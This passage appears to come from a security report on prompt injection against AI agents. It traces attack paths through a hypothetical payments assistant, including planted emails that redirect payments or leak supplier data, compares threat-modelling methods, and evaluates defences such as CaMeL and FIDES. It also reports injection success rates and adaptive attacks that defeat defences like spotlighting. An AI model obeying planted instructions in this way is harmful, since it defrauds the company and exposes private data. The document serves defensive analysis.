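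But the assistant can change that address too, so an outsider could first get a new contact address into the record and then ask for the data. The mail tool would approve the recipient for the same bad reason that the payment tool approved the account. This cut therefore turns the sequence "read email, update record, send email", which previously added no risk, into an attack. An analyst has to trace the paths again after choosing each cut.

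Employees should confirm new contact addresses as well as account numbers. Even then, a dishonest supplier with a genuine address could ask for a rival's prices. The company could prevent this by limiting each session to one supplier's messages and record, much as Invariant Labs proposed one repository per session for GitHub. But the assistant could no longer compare two suppliers' offers in one session, which some departments would miss. Removing the assistant's access to the notes field would block attacks that rely on stored instructions.

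Staff could instead approve every outgoing email. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through such approvals without reading them, which gives only the illusion of oversight. Staff are more likely to look carefully at a few confirmations a month for changed account numbers than at dozens of replies a day.

Three of the possible attacks pass through the update tool, so it is a good place to concentrate effort: the redirected payment, the stored instruction and the changed contact address. In February 2026 MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE list, applied the same idea to a real agent, OpenClaw. It mapped attacks step by step and looked for "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers depend (MITRE, 2026). Every attack path in the payments assistant also passes through reading email, but the department can't remove that step because the assistant needs it to do its job.

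### Testing, and testing again

Each cut needs its own test that bypasses the model. The tester calls the update tool directly with a new account number and confirms that the tool rejects it. Such a test could have shown Google's operators that Gemini CLI ignored their list of permitted commands. Because the code is deterministic, a few such tests are usually enough.

Where the company relies on the model to resist an instruction, it needs far more runs. Suppose a tester sends the same malicious email n times to a copy of the assistant and it never leaks anything. The highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

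(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 20 clean runs, p is about 14%. Lowering p to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and Snyk Labs argues that even 1% is an ongoing risk for an agent that reads new text all day. The formula assumes the runs are independent and the email stays the same. An attacker can try other wordings, so the true risk may be higher.

A threat model describes the assistant as it was when the model was made. A sixth tool would raise the number of sequences from 780 to 1,554. If that tool read web pages, it would also add a source. A line in the system prompt telling the assistant to act promptly on suppliers' requests could make an existing path easier to follow. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call the growing gap between the model and the system "drift" and consider it the main problem. Their open-source scanner, TITO, runs whenever a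 developer proposes a change to the code. It can limit its report to the threats the change adds, so developers don't have to reread old ones, and it can block the change if a new threat is serious enough.

This works for changes to the code that TITO scans. Suppose the finance director lets suppliers edit their own details on a website. Outsiders can then write directly to a record that the payment check relies on, but the assistant's code hasn't changed, so the scan doesn't detect the problem. Someone has to be responsible for the threat model and be told about changes like this one.

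### STRIDE and the supplier record

Several published methods offer a more systematic way to find such flaws. STRIDE is the oldest one that analysts now apply to agents. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* credits Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg with developing it at Microsoft in the 1990s. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them, then asks which of the six threats apply to each part.

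Bishop Fox, a security company, argues that STRIDE fails for agents because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. If the analyst draws the assistant as one box, the diagram hides most of what happens inside it, but drawing each tool and carrier separately removes much of the difficulty.

STRIDE then works well for the altered bank details. The analyst asks about spoofing because the sender of an email is an outside party, and about tampering because the supplier record is a data store. With those two questions, the analyst can work out most of the fraud, but nothing in STRIDE prompts them to ask what Friday's payment check relies on. The leak fits under information disclosure, but STRIDE has no category for text that changes what a process does next.

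STRIDE, the older method, covers more agent failures than some writers recognize. Snyk's *How AI Agents Still Break Security When Nothing Is Broken* cites a failure at ServiceNow, a maker of business software, as a case with no traditional vulnerability. But by Snyk's account, the agent accepted an unverified identity supplied by the caller, which is a form of spoofing, a threat STRIDE has included from the start.

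### MAESTRO's layers

Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome, in February 2025 (Huang 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*). It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, security and compliance, evaluation and observability, and the agent ecosystem (IriusRisk, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling*). The analyst looks for threats in each layer, then for threats that cross layers. A second version, *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released on 22 June, is out for open peer review. It has ten layers in three domains, and some of the layers cover governance, monitoring and identity across the whole system.

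In the payments assistant, an analyst using MAESTRO would consider false entries in the supplier records when examining the data layer, and could connect an email to the payment it affects when looking for threats that cross layers. The analyst would also ask questions that the five-tool table leaves out, such as who runs the server and whether anyone would notice a leak from the logs. But updating a record and scheduling a payment are both tool calls, so they could easily end up in the same layer, and an analyst looking only for threats that cross layers might not connect them.

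Assigning a step to a layer can be ambiguous because Leath and Huang use layer 4 for tools and their effects on the outside world in one passage and for deployment infrastructure in another. Two teams could therefore describe the same path differently, which matters mostly when they compare reports.

Leath and Huang also give the most detailed account of MAESTRO in use. They ran TITO on an agent that could run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats in about three seconds. The most convincing result is a path from the user's text through the model to all five tools, with no permission check along it.

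The finding that TITO rated critical is less convincing. The scanner reported that the agent sent its OpenAI key to an external address in the header of a web request. Programs normally identify themselves to OpenAI this way, so the scanner flagged normal use unless the address belonged to somebody else. For another agent, TITO produced 204 recommendations, more than most teams would read. Leath and Huang say that every agent with tools has critical findings. If so, the label does little to help a company decide which agent to fix first.

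### OWASP's list, toxic flows and the Ferrag model

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web flaws, published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 people contributed, according to OWASP (2025). OWASP published a separate list for language model applications in August 2026.

The ten entries name kinds of risk. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces entries such as agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, and human-agent trust exploitation. The leak of supplier data fits goal hijack, followed by tool misuse, and the altered record is close to memory poisoning. Neither goal hijack nor memory poisoning would lead an analyst to the payment check, and goal hijack is misleading for the bank details, since the assistant pursued its proper goal throughout. But the entry on human trust would prompt the analyst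 to ask about the employee who approves invoices, and so bring back the path dropped in the sequence count. The list also has an entry for rogue agents, which covers the case with no attacker.

Toxic flow analysis comes closest to the method in the example. Invariant Labs, by then the research division of Snyk, released a preview of a program for it in July 2025. The program builds a graph of possible tool sequences and labels each tool by how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then scores the sequences that would break a security rule. It can also take in records of the agent's actions at runtime. Snyk's *Agent Scan* now searches for toxic flows.

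The labels fit the leak of supplier data better than they fit the altered bank details. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as one that runs from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and on to a point where the data leaves. The bank-details path has no such instructions and no data leaves, so it falls outside both this definition and Willison's lethal trifecta. Invariant Labs' wording is broader, and a company could add payments as a kind of sink. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an assessment by a software consultancy, called the technique promising but still in its early stages.

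*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) instead catalogues more than thirty attack techniques in four domains. Input manipulation covers planted instructions. Model compromise covers backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model. System and privacy attacks include placing false documents where an agent will retrieve them. Protocol vulnerabilities concern MCP and the standards agents use to communicate with each other.

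The catalogue is most useful for checking the list of sources. An analyst who went through Ferrag's domains would notice the assumption in the payments example that the model itself was sound. The catalogue helps much less with paths, because a domain describes how an attack begins or which part it targets. Ferrag and colleagues call their work the first unified threat model for the whole agent ecosystem, but a reader would still have to work out how a false bank account gets from an email to a payment.

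| Method | Status in late 2026 | Altered bank details | Supplier data sent out | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Long established | Likely, through spoofing and tampering | Partly | Questions about verifying identity |
| MAESTRO | Version 2 under open review | Likely, if the analyst links data to payments | Likely | Infrastructure, monitoring and governance |
| OWASP's agentic list | 2026 edition, published December 2025 | Partly, as memory poisoning | Likely | The misled human approver |
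| Toxic flow analysis | In Snyk's scanner | Unlikely without a label for payments | Very likely | Automatic search across many tools |
| Ferrag's four domains | Survey of 2025 | Partly | Likely, as input manipulation | Backdoored models and protocol attacks |

These are judgements about the questions each method leads an analyst to ask, and a good analyst would find more with any of them. Bishop Fox recommends using STRIDE and MAESTRO together. For this assistant, STRIDE and toxic flow analysis would take less work, since together they lead to both of the paths worked through above.

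### Guidance from NIST and MITRE

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not yet offer a finished set of security controls for agents. It asked the public for information on agent security in January 2026, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported the answers in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting. The document reports these opinions but does not give companies guidance.

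NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, it plans one set of controls for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. In October 2026 the project page offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. Readers may need to search for the project under its earlier name, COSAiS, which NIST changed on 20 October 2026 after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

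MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is more immediately useful. It describes techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and an analyst can go through it to look for sources and sinks missing from a diagram. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that ATLAS moved to monthly updates and that one project helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and more than 10 countermeasures, with wider coverage of agents. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists the catalogue data as version 2026.07. Monthly updates help keep the catalogue current, but a small accounts department is unlikely to revise its threat model that often. Similarly, Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) argues that the cost of complying with any future rules would fall harder on smaller firms.

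### What a threat model can miss

The payments assistant was easy to model because its tools were few and fixed. Many agents can gain new tools while running, for example when a user connects another MCP server, and the analyst can't label those tools in advance. A company can forbid new tools, or it can treat each one as both a source and a sink until somebody has reviewed it, which is safe but blocks many useful combinations.

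The assistant's steps also vary between runs, and a list of possible sequences doesn't show how often each one happens. Timing can also create a vulnerability. Snyk Labs describes two agents that share a list of access rights. One grants a contractor access to a document, and the other revokes it shortly afterwards because it breaks company policy, but the contractor downloads the document in between. Both agents did their jobs and made their calls in the intended order. The accounts department would have the same problem if staff reviewed changed bank details every evening but the bank sent payments in the afternoon.

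Analysts can never be sure that a list of attack paths is complete, as Microsoft found with EchoLeak. In the example, a rule that looked sensible removed the path through the human approver from the list. Using more than one method reduces the risk of missing a path, because different methods miss different paths, but cannot remove it.

There is very little evidence that threat models of agents prevent incidents. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent they had built. Leath and Huang say teams using their scanner consistently report a measurable change in how developers work, but they publish no measurements. Most of the other advocates sell related products. OWASP's list may reflect real incidents, as TechRepublic reports in *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, but that would only show that the list's categories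 are relevant.

A fair trial of the methods would not cost much. Researchers could give several teams of analysts the same workflows with known flaws, assign each team a method, and record how many flaws each team found and how long it took. The 20 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities on which Lv's team tested AgentLens would be a reasonable starting set. The trial would measure only how well each method finds flaws. To learn whether finding them reduces losses, researchers would need incident records from companies that do and don't keep threat models, and companies rarely publish such records.

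## Defences: training the model to resist, and enforcing rules outside it

Many of the attacks described so far worked only because a model followed instructions that a stranger had planted. If developers could train models to ignore such instructions, a company could choose a resistant model, test the rest of its software for ordinary bugs, and skip much of the tracing that the payments assistant needed. The other approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a stranger, and to rely on fixed code around it to refuse harmful calls. There is a serious case for each approach, but the best-known systems of fixed rules still keep agents from finishing many tasks, while the best models became much harder to mislead in 2026.

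Even a fully resistant model would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile data can do harm through a tool's arguments even if the agent follows no outside instructions. The false account number in the payments assistant worked this way.

### Testing the model one step at a time

A model that better resists attacks improves every agent built on it. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compares models' resistance by testing them separately from the agent. A model keeps no memory between calls, so everything that can influence its next output is in the prompt it receives. A tester can therefore take the prompt from one moment in an agent's run, insert an attack and examine a single output, without building the rest of the agent.

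A threat snapshot contains the agent's purpose and current state, the full prompt before the attack, a rule for where the attacker's text goes, and a function that scores the output from 0 to 1 on how fully it achieves the attacker's goal. In one example, a coding assistant is about to write code after reading a file of project rules that an attacker has altered. The attack succeeds if the model adds a particular malicious package to the code.

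Bazinska's team built snapshots of ten applications, each at three levels of protection, and turned them into a game. Its 947 players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers kept the 210 strongest and ran them against 34 models, five times each. A model's vulnerability score is its average over all the snapshots, attacks and repetitions.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the best score. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Letting a model reason before answering helped in most cases, except with the very smallest models. Newer and more capable models tended to be safer, though the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th. Models with published weights generally did worse than closed ones, but the comparison is uneven because closed models may have extra safeguards that their makers run outside the model.

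The ranking may overstate how well newer models resist attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was not among the seven models that players attacked, so nobody had adjusted an attack to it. Other ways of selecting attacks barely changed the ranking, but all of those attacks came from the same game.

A snapshot also leaves out most of the workflow. As Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document, or how an attack spreads after the first step. They suggest representing a longer attack as a chain of snapshots, but their benchmark tests only single steps. Snapshots can't represent an attack such as CoreBreak, in which the harness runs a forged tool call without calling the model.

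### Injection figures from 2026

AI developers report their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results for Anthropic's browser agent, and VentureBeat covers the previous model, Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) give figures for OpenAI's models. Gray Swan also launched a public tracker in late 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its first results.

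| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
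| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with planted instructions | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with planted instructions | 2.87% | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on the test method. OpenAI averaged over attacks, while Gray Swan counted whether any of 15 attempts succeeded, and the tests used different attacks. OpenAI's models also did far better when the attacker typed directly into the chat, where about 0.05% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. A company whose agent reads outside documents should ignore that lower figure.

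The agent's setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Opus 5's perfect browser result covers only 129 scenarios. Even if these are independent and typical of real use, a true failure rate of about 2.3% would still be compatible with that result, by the formula used earlier for clean test runs. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

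Gray Swan's benchmark is the more useful comparison between companies because it applies one method to all of them. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, public competitions supply the attacks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and US government AI testing institutes, report on one large competition. The spread from 2.3% to 94.3% shows that a company's choice of model greatly affects its exposure.

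### One per cent, a hundred times

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier result for Anthropic, a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

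Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. (The measured 63% matches the result in the 1% example by coincidence.) In some situations, probably almost no wording works, and an attacker who has failed fifty times often tries something similar next. The formula therefore overstates the danger of repetition, at least here, but a small success rate per attempt still adds up to a large one over many attempts.

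How much this matters depends on the workflow. An accounts mailbox accepts emails from strangers, so an attacker can send any number of them and needs only one to work. An agent that reads a few documents a month from known partners gives an attacker far fewer chances. Repeated attempts may also alert anyone monitoring for them.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these figures depend on how good the test attacks are. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers had been testing defences far too gently, using either a fixed list of old attacks or automatic searches not designed for the defence being tested. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using a method suited to each. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2026, according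 to a reference in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026).

The automated attacks all used a loop in which a program proposed attacks, scored how close each came to its goal, and used the best to produce the next batch. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand. The success rate exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

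Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. Standard attacks from a public benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive search had success rates above 95% against both defences. Nasr's team noticed that many successful attacks presented the harmful action as a necessary step before the user's task. Repeating the request does little to stop these attacks because the harmful action appears to help fulfil it.

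These results don't refute the 2026 figures. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence could fail at all, not how much effort that would take. They also tested each defence alone, whereas companies combine several. Developers have since made their own tests harder. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with an adaptive tool from Gray Swan and with professional attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, to find weaknesses and improve their resistance before release. OpenAI says its latest models had already reached the limit of the commonly used tests.

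The paper does establish that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence that a system is safe. It also casts doubt on using one model to supervise another, since an attacker can adapt to both. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute showed that planted text could mislead coding agents that approve their own commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

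### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Five of Nasr's co-authors, including Carlini, had also worked on CaMeL, a defence that does not depend on the model resisting attacks. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It develops Willison's 2023 idea of dividing an agent's work between two models so that the one with the tools never reads untrusted text.

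In CaMeL, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) explains, a privileged model processes only trusted instructions and a quarantined model handles untrusted data. The work proceeds in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. If a step involves understanding an email or a document, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
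3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything computed from that value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy and refuses the call if it breaks a rule.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) groups CaMeL with defences that enforce rules outside the model. In CaMeL, an instruction hidden in an invoice can reach the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the plan, because the plan was complete before the system opened the invoice.

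This also eases the problem that strict taint tracking has when a single model processes everything. In CaMeL, the choice of tool stays trusted because the model that makes it receives only the user's request.

### One rule, and a short run

The rules themselves can be simple. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

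R(x + y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

A rule for sending message m to recipient r can then combine both parts:

send(r, m) is allowed only if I(call) = I(r) = trusted and r ∈ R(m)

Here, I is integrity and R(m) is the set of permitted readers. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must come from a trusted source, and the recipient must be permitted to read the message. The message may contain untrusted text.

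Suppose Ann asks her agent to summarize the "Q4" folder and email the summary to John, as in the invoice errand. Ann, John and their colleague Priya are allowed to read the company's documents. Ann, John and the supplier are allowed to read the invoice.

| Step | Integrity of the result | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner takes the recipient, John, from Ann's request | Trusted | Anyone |
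| The agent reads the company's documents | Trusted | Ann, John, Priya |
| The agent reads the supplier's invoice | Untrusted | Ann, John, the supplier |
| The quarantined model summarizes all of them | Untrusted | Ann, John |
| The agent sends the summary to John | The rule allows it | |

The supplier is allowed to read the invoice but not a summary that also draws on the other documents. If a planted instruction produced a call that sent the summary to the supplier's address, the call would break the rule twice, because the address came from untrusted text and its owner has no right to read the summary. The check never examines the wording of the instruction, so cleverer wording would not help the attacker. The criticism that Nasr's team makes of filters and training therefore does not apply to rules of this kind.

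### FIDES: hiding only what is necessary

Costa's team at Microsoft built a system called FIDES around these labels. It plans one step at a time, as ordinary agents do. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents. The planning model can also read the variable itself, but the conversation then takes on the stricter label, and the rules may block later tool calls.

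Some tasks can't avoid this, because the next step depends on the content of the data. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no. That answer has little room for a planted instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to read it and continue. The isolated model then extracts the date and names into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it.

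In CaMeL, the user's request alone determines the program, which makes the plan easier to trust. FIDES can change its plan along the way, but this requires a more complicated policy about which answers are harmless. FIDES also shows the planner any data whose label is no stricter than the conversation's, so the planner has more information than in CaMeL.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. They used 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks, and ran each planner with GPT-4o. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything into one conversation, with and without policy checks. The task percentages in the table are from runs without an attack.

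| Planner | Successful injections | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The researchers emphasize that FIDES completed about 8% more tasks than a basic agent that had to obey the same rules. Most companies would first notice the gap with the unprotected agent. On a simple average over the four settings, FIDES with checks completed about 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent completed 84%. The researchers call the loss modest, which is hard to accept for GPT-4o but fits OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, somewhat better. With o1, FIDES was 16% ahead of the basic agent under the same rules, and with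 all checks off it was only 6.3% behind.

GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and current models would probably use the variables more competently. But the rules cause some of the loss. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. By the researchers' count, 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks depend on the data in this way. A better model can't complete most of these unless somebody loosens the policy. Yes-or-no answers, which the tested version did not use, might recover a few.

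The zeros for security also need explaining. Costa's team labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful injections against FIDES with checks. The researchers inspected these and decided that they were not real successes, because the policy had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only the text of an answer. This is reasonable for a test of the rules, but a user who received a falsified answer would not think the defence had worked.

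Such protection also takes extra time and money. Each question to the isolated model adds a turn, and Costa and colleagues had not optimized FIDES for speed. They suggest grouping questions and making tool calls in parallel.

CaMeL has a similar trade-off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes. Garby's own system, a small programming language for agents, has an interpreter with machine-checked proofs and always keeps its checks on. It did about as well on these tasks as CaMeL without checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that some of the loss comes from how particular systems are designed. However, the result covers only banking tasks and comes from the language's designer.

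For comparison, Task Shield uses a model to check whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a 2.07% attack success rate for it on AgentDojo, with 69.79% of tasks completed. If the set-ups were comparable, many companies would find this trade-off attractive. But the attack success rate could rise against an attacker who adapts to Task Shield.

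### Meta's Rule of Two

Both CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent's harness and label its data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply on paper. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

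An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta presents the rule as an interim measure until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta took the idea partly from Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader, so the rule also covers harmful payments and deletions.

Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without access to real private data, which removes B, though few people would want such an assistant. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant may search the web and hold the user's details, but it asks for confirmation before booking anything.

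The rule flags the payments assistant's Monday session, which has all three properties. Friday's session could pass if the analyst doesn't know that Monday's session may have copied an outsider's text into the supplier records, because Friday's input would then look trustworthy. Meta suggests filtering data by who wrote it, which would catch the copied text if the records still showed its author. FIDES would handle the same problem by keeping the label attached to the data, provided the label is saved between sessions.

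The rule is also coarser than FIDES. It treats an agent that can email only John the same as one that can email anyone, unless the developer decides that the restriction removes property C. Meta publishes no test of how many attacks the rule prevents. But a team can apply the rule in an afternoon, before writing any code, and see which capability to give up.

### What the rules let through

False content can pass every check. In the errand with John, a planted instruction could make the quarantined model write that the company had lost money when it had made a profit. The false summary would still go to the right person with the right label. Costa's team notes that an attacker could also produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message itself to come from trusted sources, but the agent could then not summarize anything a supplier had written.

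Information can also leak without appearing in any message. FIDES blocks direct flows, such as copying a secret into an email, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still be able to infer something about the data that led to those calls. Its guarantees also don't cover the timing of messages or the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues chose these limits deliberately, because a stricter guarantee would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private. Yes-or-no answers carry a related risk, because a long series of them could reveal a password even though each one reveals very little.

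Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them current. Costa's team used an email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it, but people forward emails, so the true set of readers may be larger. A company could treat a document as trusted once a classifier has found no injection in it, but this brings back the uncertainty the rules were meant to remove. Garby adds that tracking is easy to get wrong where data enters or leaves the system, and that deliberate exceptions are hard to audit.

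The usual exception is to ask the user for approval, but both Meta and Costa's team warn that tired users may approve without reading. A crude policy makes this worse because it blocks legitimate work, which leads to more requests. A precise policy leads to fewer requests but takes more effort to write. Meta also expects its rule to fit some background agents badly, since no user is there to ask.

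### What companies use in late 2026

Most of the protection in widely used products still depends on models. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft uses hardened system prompts, spotlighting and a detection service called Prompt Shields. Nasr's team defeated spotlighting more than 95% of the time when it was the only defence. Anthropic uses a classifier to check the actions of its browser extension, and coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI offer modes in which commands that a model judges safe run without the user's approval.

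Fixed rules are also in use, but most are narrow: lists of permitted commands, read-only modes, blocked links, and GitHub's option to hide issues written by people who can't change the code. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take, and that they must verify on whose behalf it acts. This is close to Hardy's point about the compiler, but it is advice to customers rather than a mechanism that enforces the rule.

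Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, and PYMNTS lists it among Microsoft's defences. It is hard to find public evidence that a large vendor runs all of a mainstream assistant on FIDES or CaMeL, and the AgentDojo results suggest why a vendor might hesitate to do so. McKerchar, of Sophos, writes that agents in companies often combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Sophos sells security products and so has an interest in such claims, but an ordinary email assistant does combine all three.

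### Which flaws each defence would stop

The table applies the defences to the kinds of flaw in the earlier cases. It assumes that the model resists every planted instruction, which no current model does, and that developers have set up the labels and policies correctly.

| Kind of flaw | Resistant model | Labels and policy checks | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions that send private data out | Stops it | Stop it if they cover every way out | Stops it by removing a capability or adding supervision |
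| Planted instructions that alter a file a later stage trusts | Stops it at the first stage | Stop it if the file keeps its label | May miss it if each stage counts as a separate session |
| False facts without instructions | Does not stop it | Stop it where the policy requires a trusted source | Leaves it to the supervisor |
| Forged tool calls, approvals or clicks | Does not stop it | Stop it only if they also verify who made the request | Does not stop it |
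| Ordinary bugs in a framework | Does not stop it | Do not stop it | Limits the damage at most |

A resistant model would have prevented the largest share of the cases that made headlines, including the leak through GitHub's server. It would do nothing about the Langflow bugs that make up most of the flaws attackers are known to have exploited, and it would not fix the missing access control that NVIDIA's testers kept finding.

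Labels and checks cover more kinds of flaw, but they also rest on assumptions. Costa's team assumes that the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A link that submits a request in the user's name breaks the assumption about user messages, and a dishonest tool provider breaks the one about tool descriptions. Bugs in the interpreter or the relay could let a call run without a check.

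EchoLeak shows why the placement of checks matters. FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, so in its usual form it could have missed a leak through Copilot's answer. Costa and colleagues say that a developer can move the check so that it also covers answers. The developer will know to do this only after noticing, by following the data through the workflow to the employee's browser, that displaying an answer can send data out.
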